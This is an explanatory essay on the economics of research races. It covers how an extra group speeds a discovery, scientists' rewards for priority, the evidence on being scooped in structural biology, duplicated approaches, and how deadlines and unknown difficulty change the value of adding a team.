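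A firm considering entry just as its rival finishes the first stage would stay out unless somebody paid it to take part. Without that payment, the speed-up from its entry falls from 15 months to zero.

*Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026) drops the assumption that the discovery rate grows in proportion to the number of firms. A follower's decision to enter then also depends on how the firms' research efforts combine. If the efforts substitute for one another, entering second is unattractive and the first mover has an advantage.

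#### Rivals that work faster

A newcomer can also speed up a discovery by making its rival hurry. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race in which firms must complete a fixed number of steps and learn about each other's progress one period late. In each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost. When two firms are level and close enough to the end for the prize to cover the expense, both take two steps at a time. A firm that falls two or more steps behind quits, and the leader returns to the slower pace.

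With six steps left, two firms that are level can finish in three periods, while a lone firm takes six. The established firm would have finished in three periods alone if it had worked at full speed, so the newcomer helps only by pushing it to work faster. This pressure lasts only while the newcomer stays close. It also depends on how long the leader takes to learn of a follower's progress, because the follower can use that delay to catch up before the leader responds. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes.

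#### Leaders that ease off

Followers do not always give up in practice. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace during 1999, and Celera completed a draft in 2000. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, uses the case to argue that a race can remain competitive even when one side starts behind. The earlier target date suggests that an established group can respond to a challenge by working faster, but the two-year change does not measure how much Celera sped up the project, since better technology might have allowed an earlier date anyway.

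In Doraszelski's model, a firm's hazard rate depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has accumulated from past work. That knowledge can lead to a discovery even if the firm does little new research, much as bacterial cultures that a laboratory has already started may still yield a result. A firm with a lot of accumulated knowledge therefore has less need to keep working hard. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, although the follower may work less at first if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates.

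A firm's reaction to a rival's progress also depends on its own stock of knowledge. A firm that already knows a lot works harder when its rival knows more, while one that knows little cuts back. A strong newcomer could therefore lead the best-prepared groups to work harder and discourage the weakest. Doraszelski had to solve the model numerically and considered only two firms, so the model is more useful for predicting the direction of a reaction than its size. Empirical studies cited in the paper find that firms that are behind try to catch up, at least in some industries.

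### What displaced groups do next

When a newcomer leads its rivals to cut back or leave, the speed-up shrinks, but the rivals' people and money become available for something else. A funder who cares about more than one result should therefore count both effects:

total benefit = v·S + U

Here S is the speed-up after all the competitors have reacted, v is the value of having the result a year sooner, and U is the value of what the displaced groups do instead, counting only work that would not have happened otherwise.

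In the example of free entry with five firms, the foundation's money displaces one group and S is zero. If the displaced group moves to another problem, on which a single group with a hazard rate of 0.1 is already working, the expected wait for that second result falls from ten years to five.

Crediting the foundation with all five years would usually be too generous, because the displaced group might have moved to the second problem anyway once somebody had solved the first. That would have happened after two years on average, and the expected wait for the second result would then have been five years and ten months. In that case, the grant brings the second result forward by ten months. If a year's delay does equal harm on both problems, this is still worth more than the four months that the subsidised group would have saved on the first problem if nobody had left.

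But the foundation could have achieved the same thing by paying the new group to work on the second problem directly, leaving five groups on the first problem and two on the second. This is also safer, because it does not depend on where a displaced group goes. That group might disband, or it might join a field that already has nine other groups, where it would save only about six weeks. It might also lose something by leaving, since Doraszelski notes that research in one race can help a firm make later discoveries.

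Displacement is sometimes useful in itself. *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question* (2025) models races for major and minor innovations side by side, and raises the concern that patents on minor innovations may divert effort from major ones. If a group leaves a race for a minor improvement to join one for a major advance, U could be much larger than the value of the time lost in the first race. If the group moves the other way, U will be small.

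Even if the displaced firm does no further research, it saves the cost of taking part, which in the example is $18.2 million, exactly what the foundation spent. The grant has in effect replaced private money, which the firm's investors can now use elsewhere. Whether this is a good outcome for the foundation depends on how much it values what the investors do with the money. If the firm joins another race that also has free entry, it will displace another group there, and the benefit will appear only where somebody takes up work that would otherwise have gone undone.

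U can also be negative. If the four rivals in the opening example each raise their hazard rate by 10 per cent, the speed-up grows from 0.50 to 0.65 years, but if the extra people and money come from other valuable research, that research suffers. If the effort that moves is equally valuable in either place, the gain from the extra speed-up cancels the loss in U. Changes in rivals' effort therefore often matter less for the total benefit than for the date of one discovery.

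## Priority as the reward for scientists

The firms in the models so far race for profits. Academic scientists can rarely sell their discoveries, because anyone can use a published result for free, but they still race, with priority as the prize. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, quote Robert Merton's 1957 remark that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is recognition for their part in it.

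Merton thought this reward system drove scientific change. According to *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), he traced priority disputes, fraud and plagiarism to the great weight the system gives to originality. He also thought that science would suffer if credit repeatedly went to the wrong people, even though the knowledge would be no poorer. Barba Navaretti and colleagues object that it is unclear how science would suffer.

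The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offered an explanation in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985, published as a book chapter in 1987) and developed it in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). They argue that rewarding whoever publishes first solves a problem for anyone who funds research.

### Why science pays whoever publishes first

Funders can't observe how hard a scientist works. As David (2003) points out in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, they can check that someone turns up at the laboratory and gives lectures, but not much more. Results don't reveal effort either, because they also depend on luck. If pay depended on effort, a scientist could slack, find nothing and claim to have worked hard, and nobody could disprove it. A fixed fee for everyone who enters a race has a similar defect, since scientists would collect it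 whatever they produced. But other scientists can check a published success, so funders can base rewards on that.

They then have to decide which successes to pay for. David contrasts research with coal mining. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, so the miner who digs it earns about the same, but nobody would pay as much for a paper that exactly repeats an earlier one.

Tennis tournaments reward runners-up for coming close, but a research funder would find this hard to do because it usually can't tell how far behind the losers were. A group that was far behind could copy the published result and claim to have found it independently. The simplest rule is therefore to give the whole reward to the first to publish.

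This rule also gives scientists a reason to disclose what they find, because they can claim a discovery only by making it public. Other scientists can then check the result, and people with skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks can use it. David adds that openness reduces duplicated research, since nobody needs to look for an answer that has already been published.

### What the rule costs

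Paying only the winner would leave scientists with all the risk of research. They couldn't shift that risk by borrowing, because a lender can't observe their effort any better than a funder can. Universities therefore pay a salary, usually in return for teaching, and add promotions and prizes for discoveries.

Suppose five equally able scientists compete for $100,000. If the winner takes everything, each gets $20,000 on average, but four will get nothing. For the same total, the funder could pay each a salary of $15,000 and give the winner a bonus of $25,000. The losers are much better off, but winning is now worth only $25,000 more than losing, so everyone has less reason to work hard. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that the best contract comes closer to a fixed fee as the research becomes riskier or the scientist more averse to risk.

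Rewarding priority encourages scientists to publish finished work, but it also gives them a reason to keep unfinished work secret, because publishing a partial result may help a rival reach a more important one. As in patent races, too many competitors may also choose the same problem.

Dasgupta and David thought these inefficiencies tolerable. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Toward a new economics of science*, they argued that scientists deal with one another repeatedly and that the resulting norms limit many of the inefficiencies. The article's conclusion, which appeared in Chinese in *通向新科学经济学* (2021), is that open science can't allocate research effort optimally but serves the long-run growth of knowledge well with whatever resources society provides.

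### Priority and patents compared

A patent also rewards the first to disclose, but it differs from priority in what happens next.

| | Priority | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | Credit, which leads to promotion, grants and prizes | A temporary right to stop others using the invention |
| Who decides what it is worth | Other scientists in the field | Buyers of the invention |
| Who pays | Mainly public funders and universities | Customers and licensees |
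| Who may use the result | Anyone | Anyone the owner permits |
| What the winner discloses | By convention, the full findings and methods | The invention, but often not the know-how needed to use it well |
| What a later independent discoverer can do | Publish for less credit and use the result freely | Use the result only with the owner's permission |

A patent needs no subsidy, but it keeps people from using knowledge that would cost nothing to share. Priority leaves the knowledge free for everyone, but somebody else has to pay for the research. The two systems may also reward different people. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that the profits from a commercial application usually go to whoever adapted a scientific principle, even if that person's only contribution was to see its use more clearly.

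Priority races and patent races also differ in the duplication they cause after the race. Rivals can build on a result once a scientist has published it, whereas a firm's patent gives them a reason to look for another way of making the same product, and knowing that a solution exists helps them find one. A planner would count that search as duplicated effort unless it led to something better or cheaper.

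The transistor shows how the two rewards can conflict. John Bardeen and William Brattain invented it at Bell Laboratories in late December 1947. They wanted to publish to secure their priority, while the company wanted to understand the device better for its patent applications. Bell filed the first application in February 1948 and kept the invention secret for about seven months, until just before the inventors' paper appeared. Anyone else trying to invent such a device during those months was working on a problem that Bell had already solved.

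### When scientists crowd a problem

Scientists who join a race for a famous problem have to put other work aside. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model the decision to join. Each scientist has an amount k of "scientific capital", which covers ability, equipment, money and contacts, and solves a problem of difficulty d at a constant hazard rate of k/d. The first to solve it takes the whole prize, V. Everyone who joins pays a fixed cost F and gives up ordinary research worth x per unit of capital per year.

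If the participants have K units of capital between them, the race lasts d/K years on average, and a scientist with k units wins with probability k/K. The expected prize is therefore V·k/K, and the ordinary research given up is worth x·k·d/K. Subtracting both costs from the expected prize gives

(V − x·d)·k/K − F

A scientist joins if this is at least zero.

In one of their examples, three linguists consider trying to decode some Palaeolithic symbols. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty is 5, x is 1 and the fixed cost is 4. If Alice and Bob take part, Alice's expected payoff is 6 and Bob's is 1, while Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them. Alice and Carol could also form a stable pair, because Bob would then lose 0.05 by joining. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first outcome more plausible, because Carol would lose far more than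 Bob by entering by mistake, and Bob would give up more than Carol by staying out. In general, they predict that the scientists with the most capital will take on a big new problem and the rest will keep to their usual research.

Alice alone would need six months on average to find the solution, and Bob's entry shortens that by two months. Bob's expected payoff is 5 before subtracting his fixed cost, but Alice's expected payoff falls by the same amount, from 11 to 6. For the two of them together, Bob's entry only adds a second fixed cost. The only people who gain are those who benefit from having the answer two months earlier.

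Suppose society discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and has the same costs as the scientists. The two months that Bob saves then justify his fixed cost only if the discovery is worth at least 505 to society, or 25 times the prize. Carol would save a further 26 days, which would justify a third fixed cost only if the discovery were worth at least about 1,180, or 59 times the prize. Two scientists are therefore too many if the discovery is worth less than 505, too few if it is worth more than about 1,180, and the best number for society if its value is in between.

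Bergstrom and colleagues prove that both errors are possible. Crowding is most likely when a problem carries a lot of prestige relative to its practical value and a strong group is already working on it. Bergstrom and colleagues also criticise models of science in which society values a discovery but doesn't care when it arrives. In these models, a second group would be worthless unless the first might never succeed.

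#### Publishing partial results

The priority rule also affects who stays in a race with several stages. In another example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, must solve two stages in order. If whoever finishes the first stage publishes it at once, Elton drops out, because the second stage alone is not worth its fixed cost. Solving both stages then takes 2.44 units of time on average. If only the complete solution earns a reward, both scientists stay until the end and the average falls to 2.31, even though each may have to solve the first stage separately.

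Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that society is better off without the partial publication, but recalculating from their inputs gives the opposite answer. Without the publication, the earlier solution is worth about 1.0 more to society, but the extra research time costs about 3.3 more, and Elton also has to pay the fixed cost of the second stage. The example still shows that openness can delay a result by changing who takes part, and that a faster result is not always worth the additional work.

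### How much the loser gets

These models assume that the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein test this assumption in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field suits this test because two groups studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, usually with the same method.

Its results also go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which holds more than 150,000 structures. Most journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper on it. The archive keeps the structure confidential until the paper is published, usually two to six months after the deposit. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year.

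Hill and Stein use the deposit and release dates to find races. If a second group deposited its structure before the first group's structure was released, it must have finished without seeing that structure. The group whose structure is released first wins, and the other is "scooped". Because every deposit eventually becomes public, the archive also includes losing groups that never published a paper, which a search of journals would miss.

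In one race, two groups determined the structure of a complex of two proteins, one of them an enzyme that helps break down toxins. A group at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a group at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine group deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden group, and the Irvine structure was released in June, two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39. The Leiden group noted in its paper that the two structures were essentially identical.

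Hill and Stein find 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. The count includes only races that both groups finished, so it leaves out every group that gave up when a rival published.

Scooped projects were only slightly less likely to lead to a paper, but their papers appeared in less prominent journals and received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years. The loser therefore received about 79 citations for every 100 to the winner, or 44 per cent of their combined total.

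The comparison would be misleading if better groups usually won. Winning projects were slightly more likely to come from one of the top 50 universities (28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of losing projects), but adjusting for differences like this hardly changes the results.

#### Where the penalty comes from

Most of the penalty comes from where the papers are published. When both groups published in ranked journals, the loser received 16 per cent fewer citations, but only 4 per cent fewer after adjusting for the journal. Of the scooped papers that reached leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, 90 per cent were already under review when the rival structure came out. Editors seem reluctant to accept a scooped paper submitted after that.

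The penalty also grows with the delay. Groups that came second by less than a month lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. Part of this loss may occur because weaker papers take longer to publish. Reputation affected citations more than priority did. When a well-regarded group beat a little-known one, it received 65 per cent of their combined citations, but a little-known group that beat a well-regarded one received only 46 per cent.

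Losing a race may do more harm to a scientist's career than to a single paper. Over the next five years, scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations for their other work. Those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer and were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything more in the life sciences. These losses are serious, but the winner is still far from taking all of the reward.

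But the finding does not refute Dasgupta and David's explanation. They argued that runners-up go unrewarded because they can't prove they worked independently. Runners-up in the Protein Data Bank can prove it, because the deposit date shows they had finished before the winner's structure became public. If Dasgupta and David are right, the penalty should therefore be smaller here than in a field without such a record. Groups that lost before depositing their structures, and so lacked this proof, did suffer a larger citation penalty, of 28 per cent. But they also published much later, which could explain the difference.

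Hill and Stein think their broad conclusions may apply to similar life sciences. They suggest the penalty for coming second could be smaller in economics, where two papers on one question are rarely so alike, and larger in pure mathematics, where a second proof adds less than a second experiment.

### What scientists expect

In 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 replied. The table compares their answers with the most similar races in the archive, those in which the loser was scooped early and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

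| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the expected loss from being scooped. The scientists' answers imply a loss of about 16 per cent of a winning paper's citations, compared with about 1 per cent in the closest comparison. The question may explain part of the gap, because respondents may have counted rival papers that overlap with theirs without describing the same structure. Only 9 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to answer. These explanations probably don't account for all of such a large gap.

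### What this means for duplicated effort

A smaller penalty for finishing second gives groups less reason to hurry but can make them more willing to enter a crowded race. Suppose two groups both finish, their papers receive 100 citations in total, and the weaker group has a one-in-four chance of being first.

| Split between winner and loser | Gain from winning rather than losing | Weaker group's expected citations |
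|---|---|---|
| 100–0 (winner-take-all) | 100 | 25 |
| 71–29 (what scientists expect) | 42 | 40 |
| 56–44 (what Hill and Stein find) | 12 | 47 |

With the actual split of citations, the weaker group can expect almost twice as many as under winner-take-all, although its chance of bringing the result sooner is the same. If that reward attracts it to a problem that a stronger group is about to solve, most of its work will probably duplicate the stronger group's. This is less wasteful if the field needs independent confirmation, which the second structure provides.

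A softer penalty also gives losers a reason to carry on. In the earlier models with running costs, everyone stops as soon as somebody wins, but most scooped structural biologists publish anyway. For groups that have already deposited a structure, this mainly means finishing a paper. Groups that lost at an earlier stage but carried on released their structures about two years after the winner on average.

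Some of that later work adds to the winner's. Compared with groups scooped after depositing, these groups were more likely to include several structures in their paper and to write about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that relies on an existing, similar structure, which suggests they learned from the winner's structure. The sample leaves out groups that gave up before depositing anything, so it can't show how often a loss ends a project.

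Scientists' exaggerated fears have the opposite effects, because groups decide whether to enter a race and how fast to work based on the penalty they expect. In the example, the expected split makes winning seem three and a half times as valuable as it is, which encourages haste. Hill and Stein report in a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, that scientists complete the most contested structures faster but less well. But the weaker group expects 40 citations when it would get 47, so it is less likely to enter. Fear of being scooped may therefore prevent some crowding.

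But fear also makes scientists secretive, and groups that don't know about each other can't avoid repeating each other's work. In the survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never circulate their findings before a journal publishes them. Correcting their beliefs could reduce this kind of duplication, but it could also draw more groups to the most popular problems. Hill and Stein's data do not show which effect would be larger.

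Journals face the same trade-off when they promise to consider scooped papers, as *PLoS Biology* has done since 2018. The promise protects a group that has nearly finished when a rival publishes, and it gives the field a second, independent result. It could also encourage groups to start work on a problem that others are about to solve. A journal could limit this by considering scooped papers only for a few months after the first paper is published, since a group that started much later than the winner would probably miss the deadline.

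## When groups try similar things or face unknown difficulty

So far we have assumed that each group in a race has an independent chance of success and that everyone knows how hard the problem is. In practice, competitors read the same literature and often pick the same approach, and nobody knows in advance whether a problem will take months or decades. Both facts change how much time one more group saves.

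Dasgupta and Maskin model how research groups choose their approaches. Two groups each pick a project, and each project produces a result of uncertain quality. Society benefits only from the better result, and the group that produces it collects the full value of that result. The number of groups is fixed, so any waste comes from which projects they choose, not from too many groups entering.

Suppose one group will produce a result worth 7, and its rival can improve its own result from 6 to 8. Society gains only 1, because it would have had the 7 anyway, but the rival gains the full 8, because it would otherwise have lost. Dasgupta and Maskin use this difference to show that competitors choose projects that are too similar, too fast and too risky, though each conclusion needs further assumptions.

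### Why competitors choose similar projects

Suppose two groups are pursuing a discovery worth 100. A popular approach works with probability 0.5 and an unusual one with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If both groups use the same approach, they succeed or fail together. Whenever both succeed, they share the 100.

| | Both use the popular approach | One group switches |
|---|---|---|
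| Chance that somebody succeeds | 50% | 65% |
| Expected prize of the group that switches | 25 | 22.5 |
| Expected prize of the other group | 25 | 42.5 |

Switching raises the chance of a discovery by 15 percentage points, but the group that switches loses 2.5 points while its rival gains 17.5, so neither group switches. A group that tries something different makes it more likely that its rival will be the only one to succeed, and it gets nothing in return.

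Dasgupta and Maskin prove the general result by assuming that more similar projects have more closely linked outcomes and that unusual projects cost more. Without some such drawback, two risk-neutral groups would choose projects as different as possible, which is also what a planner would want. In a version where every project either succeeds or fails, the drawback of unusual projects is a lower chance of success. In this version, the result holds even if groups dislike risk and the winner captures only part of the discovery's value.

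Other models reach different conclusions, and *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) reviews several of them. In a 1986 model by Bhattacharya and Mookerjee, identical firms specialise exactly as much as is best for society if they are not too averse to risk, but duplicate too little if they are very risk-averse. In a 2016 model by Igor Letina, firms duplicate the cheap approaches, and fewer firms develop the expensive ones. The argument that groups choose approaches that are too similar is therefore strongest where the obvious approach is also the cheapest or the most likely to work.

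Counting repeated discoveries can't settle the question, because even a planner would accept some of them in order to have groups work in parallel. Dasgupta and Maskin end by telling academics that their projects are "far too similar!", but they call their conclusion tentative.

### Why competitors hurry and gamble

Dasgupta and Maskin derive their result on speed by treating quality as the inverse of development time and assuming that the groups' outcomes are independent. A group that spends more is more likely to finish early, and each group overspends because it ignores its rival's losses, as in Loury's patent races.

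The finding on risk concerns projects with the same average quality but different spreads. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one group's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6.

With two narrow projects, the better result is worth 4.67 on average, and each group expects half of that. If the rival switches to a project with a wider range of outcomes, that average rises to 4.89. Society gains 0.22 because it can ignore a bad result and use a good one. The rival gains 0.28, and the other group loses 0.06. The extra risk therefore benefits society in this example, but it benefits the rival more. If the wider project cost an extra 0.25, the rival would still choose it, even though society would lose.

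This result holds only if very good outcomes are not too rare. If the chance of an outcome falls steeply as its quality rises, a gamble may take little from the other group, and the proof does not apply.

Competitors spend too much on finishing early and on gambles, but too little on unusual approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open how these three biases together affect total spending.

### Repeating a promising method

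Two groups that use the same method do not always waste effort, because even a method that works may take a long time to yield a result. Das and Klein study two firms that can each use an established method or a new one. The new method is either faster than the established one for both firms or never works for either. Each firm sees what the other is trying, so both become more pessimistic about the new method every month it fails.

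When the two firms are equally good at using the new method, both use it for exactly as long as a planner would want, however strong the patent is. This isn't duplicated effort in the sense used here, because two firms with a good method finish sooner than one. The outcome changes when one firm is better at using the method.

Suppose the established method gives each firm a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. The new method, if it works, gives the stronger firm a hazard rate of 0.4 and the weaker firm 0.2. Both firms start 80 per cent confident that it works, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. According to Das and Klein's formulas, a planner would move the weaker firm back to the established method once confidence fell to 74 per cent, after about seven months without success. In a winner-take-all race, the weaker firm keeps using the new method until confidence falls to 42 per cent, after almost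 three years.

The planner wants the weaker firm to switch early because the stronger one will keep testing the new method anyway. If that method turns out to be a dead end, the weaker firm will already have been working on the alternative. But the weaker firm has a reason to stay with the new method, since each further failure leads its rival to abandon sooner the method that gives the rival an advantage. In this example, the excessive duplication lengthens the average wait from 3.17 years to 3.29, or by about six weeks.

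Das and Klein also state that the wait is shortest when the weaker firm switches at the point where both methods offer it the same hazard rate, here 50 per cent confidence. They conclude that weak patents lead to too little duplication. But in this example, switching at that point gives an average wait of 3.25 years, longer than with the planner's earlier switch. At 50 per cent confidence, the remaining wait averages 6.2 years if the new method is a dead end and 2.8 years if it works. An immediate success therefore saves more time when the new method is a dead end, and in that case only the established method can provide it. Das and Klein's finding that the weaker firm duplicates more than a planner would want does not depend on their claim about the shortest wait.

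### When a newcomer may copy an existing approach

The simplest way to allow for copying is to estimate the probability c that the newcomer will repeat an existing approach so closely that it can't finish first. In that case it saves no time. Otherwise it saves as much as an independent group, so its average speed-up is

(1 − c)/(n(n + 1)h)

If four groups each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, adding a fifth with the same rate brings the result forward by six months on average. A 40 per cent chance that the fifth group copies one of the others reduces this to 3.6 months.

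One way to estimate c is to count the plausible approaches. If four of ten equally good approaches are in use and the newcomer picks at random, c is 0.4. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski 2018) models firms that choose research projects without coordinating. Some projects attract several firms and others none, so the economy misses some innovations and duplicates others. If five groups each choose at random from five approaches, they will try only 3.4 of them on average.

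The formula assumes that the existing groups are not copying each other. If they are, n should be the number of distinct approaches. Four groups that share two approaches are no faster than two groups, so a newcomer with a third approach saves 20 months instead of six. So even in a crowded field, a group that does something different can bring the result much sooner.

A different approach can be worth funding even if it is less promising. A fifth group with a new approach and a hazard rate of only 0.05 saves 3.3 months when the other four are independent. A fifth group with the usual hazard rate of 0.1 would save less than that if it had more than a 44 per cent chance of copying another group's approach.

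The estimate of c should cover only work that would finish no sooner than the original. Two teams that share a method may still make different mistakes, recruit different people or run their experiments in a different order, so the second team can finish first if the method works, as in Das and Klein's model. Two teams waiting for the same missing dataset are closer to pure copies, even if their methods differ.

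### Stepping on toes

Economists who study growth use a broader measure of diminishing returns to research at any one time. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call these diminishing returns the "stepping on toes effect". In their model, the number of new designs each year is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of new designs. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the number by about 41 per cent.

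Applied to a race, this gives a total hazard rate of h·n^λ instead of hn. The expected wait is 1/(h·n^λ), and one more group removes a fraction

1 − (n/(n + 1))^λ

of it. With λ = 0.5, a fifth group cuts the wait by 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the groups were independent.

This percentage applies to the wait that the field faces. If each group alone would take ten years, four groups would take two and a half years if they were independent (λ = 1) and five years if λ = 0.5. A fifth group saves about six months in either case, because 20 per cent of two and a half years is about as much as 11 per cent of five. But if the four existing groups are known to need two and a half years, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the fifth group's saving from six months to 3.2.

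Jones and Williams attribute a λ below 1 partly to patent races. But in the memoryless model, racing alone does not bring λ below 1, because the hazard rates of independent groups add up. A λ below 1 requires overlapping approaches, shared bottlenecks or less capable entrants.

#### What the estimates measure

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2, which implies very strong diminishing returns. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour.

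A low estimate of λ can also come from poor data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of a study that uses patent counts to measure research effort. If a change in the law leads firms to file more patents without doing more research, progress will seem to respond weakly to effort, and the estimate will be too low.

Erdil and colleagues found their best data in computer chess. They compared improvements in the open-source chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests its developers ran each day, and estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08). This estimate measures the return to more testing within one cooperative project, so it may not apply to a rival team that starts a separate project. The developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would bias the estimate.

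For the American economy as a whole, the same method gives a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is consistent with almost any plausible value. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 66 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent observations. Either a lower λ or a faster decline in the supply of easy ideas could explain why progress has not kept up with spending, and the data can't distinguish between them.

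For the same reason, another common statistic, the "returns to research effort", can't be used in place of λ. It is λ divided by β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.83, or that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. A fifth group would cut the wait by 20 per cent in the first case and by about 13 per cent in the second. The paper lists duplication among the reasons why extra researchers may add less and less, but the ratio does not show how much duplication there is.

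An experiment with AI agents comes closer to adding whole groups. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, had automated laboratories look for better ways of prompting a language model to solve mathematics problems. One laboratory that could build on its own earlier reports improved the model's accuracy by 11.4 per cent relative to its starting point. Three laboratories that shared their reports improved it by 13.7 per cent, faster but at a higher computing cost. Tripling the number of laboratories increased the final gain by only a fifth. This may be partly because the remaining problems were harder, so the result does not give a value for λ either.

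The table applies several values to a field where four groups would take two and a half years.

| λ | Basis | Cut in the wait from a fifth group | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent groups | 20% | 6.0 months |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 11% | 3.2 months |
| 0.39 | Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | 8% | 2.5 months |
| 0.2 | Average estimate (Sequeira and Neves) | 4% | 1.3 months |

The lower rows are better read as warnings than as forecasts, because the published figures measure how the output of a whole economy, industry or project responds to money, people or tests, not how one more independent team changes the date of a single discovery.

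A low λ does not mean that society does too much research. Jones and Williams calibrated a growth model that includes duplication and found that the economy usually does too little, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value they create. The exceptions were cases with both an extremely strong stepping-on-toes effect and a very high real interest rate.

### Routine work with a predictable finish

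Much engineering is more predictable than a memoryless race. A competent team might need between 9 and 21 months to build a piece of software, with every date in between equally likely. The window of possible finishing dates is then w = 12 months wide.

If n independent teams start together, their finishing dates divide the window into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. The first team therefore finishes w/(n + 1) after the window opens, on average. One more team shortens this to w/(n + 2), so its speed-up is

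w/(n + 1) − w/(n + 2) = w/((n + 1)(n + 2))

With one team already working, a second brings the result two months sooner. The memoryless formula gives seven and a half months for a project with the same average length of 15 months. With four teams already working, a fifth saves 12 days, compared with about 23 under the memoryless formula.

The time a second team saves depends only on the width of the window, not on the length of the project. If the same software took between 24 and 30 months, a second team would save just one month, even though the project is longer. However many teams work on it, none can finish before the window opens. The window should exclude delays that affect every team alike. If all the teams must wait for the same hardware, uncertainty about its delivery date widens the range of finishing dates but gives a second team no extra chance to finish first.

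A late start is especially costly in this kind of work. If the second team starts d months after the first, its average speed-up is

(w − d)³/(6w²)

With a 12-month window, starting three months late reduces the speed-up from two months to about 25 days, and starting six months late reduces it to about eight days. A team that starts 12 months late can't finish first. But in a memoryless race that nobody has won yet, a late start doesn't change the speed-up.

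### Problems of unknown difficulty

All these calculations need an estimate of how long the work will take, but often a problem could be easy or nearly impossible. Suppose four groups are working on a problem that is equally likely to be easy for all of them or hard for all of them. Each group's hazard rate is 0.5 a year if the problem is easy and 0.01 a year if it is hard.

If the problem is easy, the four groups need six months on average, and adding a fifth group saves 1.2 months. If it is hard, they need 25 years on average, and adding a fifth group saves five years. The average speed-up is 2.55 years, and 98 per cent of it comes from the hard case.

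The correct method is to calculate the speed-up for each level of difficulty and then average the results. Averaging the hazard rates first gives a mean of 0.255 and a speed-up of only 2.4 months, which is much too low.

Few funders would pay for a team just because it might produce a result in 20 years instead of 25. They may need the result by a certain date, after which it will be useless or replaced by something else. If the discovery is T years away and the deadline is D years away, the time people spend without the result before the deadline is min(T, D), the smaller of the two.

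With a total hazard rate of H, the chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht). Adding up this chance over every moment until the deadline gives the expected time without the result:

E[min(T, D)] = ∫₀ᴰ e^(−Ht) dt = (1 − e^(−HD))/H

The speed-up within the deadline is this quantity without the newcomer minus its value with the newcomer. With a three-year deadline, the speed-up is 0.499 − 0.400 = 0.099 years in the easy case and 2.827 − 2.786 = 0.041 years in the hard case.

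| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait with four groups | 6 months | 25 years | 12.75 years |
| Speed-up with no deadline | 1.2 months | 5 years | 2.55 years |
| Speed-up within three years | 1.19 months | 0.49 months | 0.84 months |
| Rise in the chance of success within three years | 0.2 points | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |

The deadline cuts the average speed-up from 2.55 years to less than a month. About 70 per cent of the benefit now comes from the easy case, whereas most of it came from the hard case before. When a problem is so hard that nobody is likely to solve it in time, a newcomer saves about hD²/2, however many others are trying. This saving is small because any success would probably come shortly before the deadline or after it.

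The last row applies to a funder who only cares whether the result arrives by the deadline. For that funder, the fifth group is useful mainly if the problem is hard, because the other four would almost certainly solve an easy one within three years. A funder therefore has to decide whether each month of earlier use matters, or only meeting the deadline.

#### What a year of failure reveals

Groups learn about the difficulty of a problem by failing to solve it. If the four groups have not succeeded after a year, the chance that the problem is easy falls from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. Although each group's hazard rate is constant, an observer who doesn't know the difficulty should now expect a lower rate from every group than at the start.

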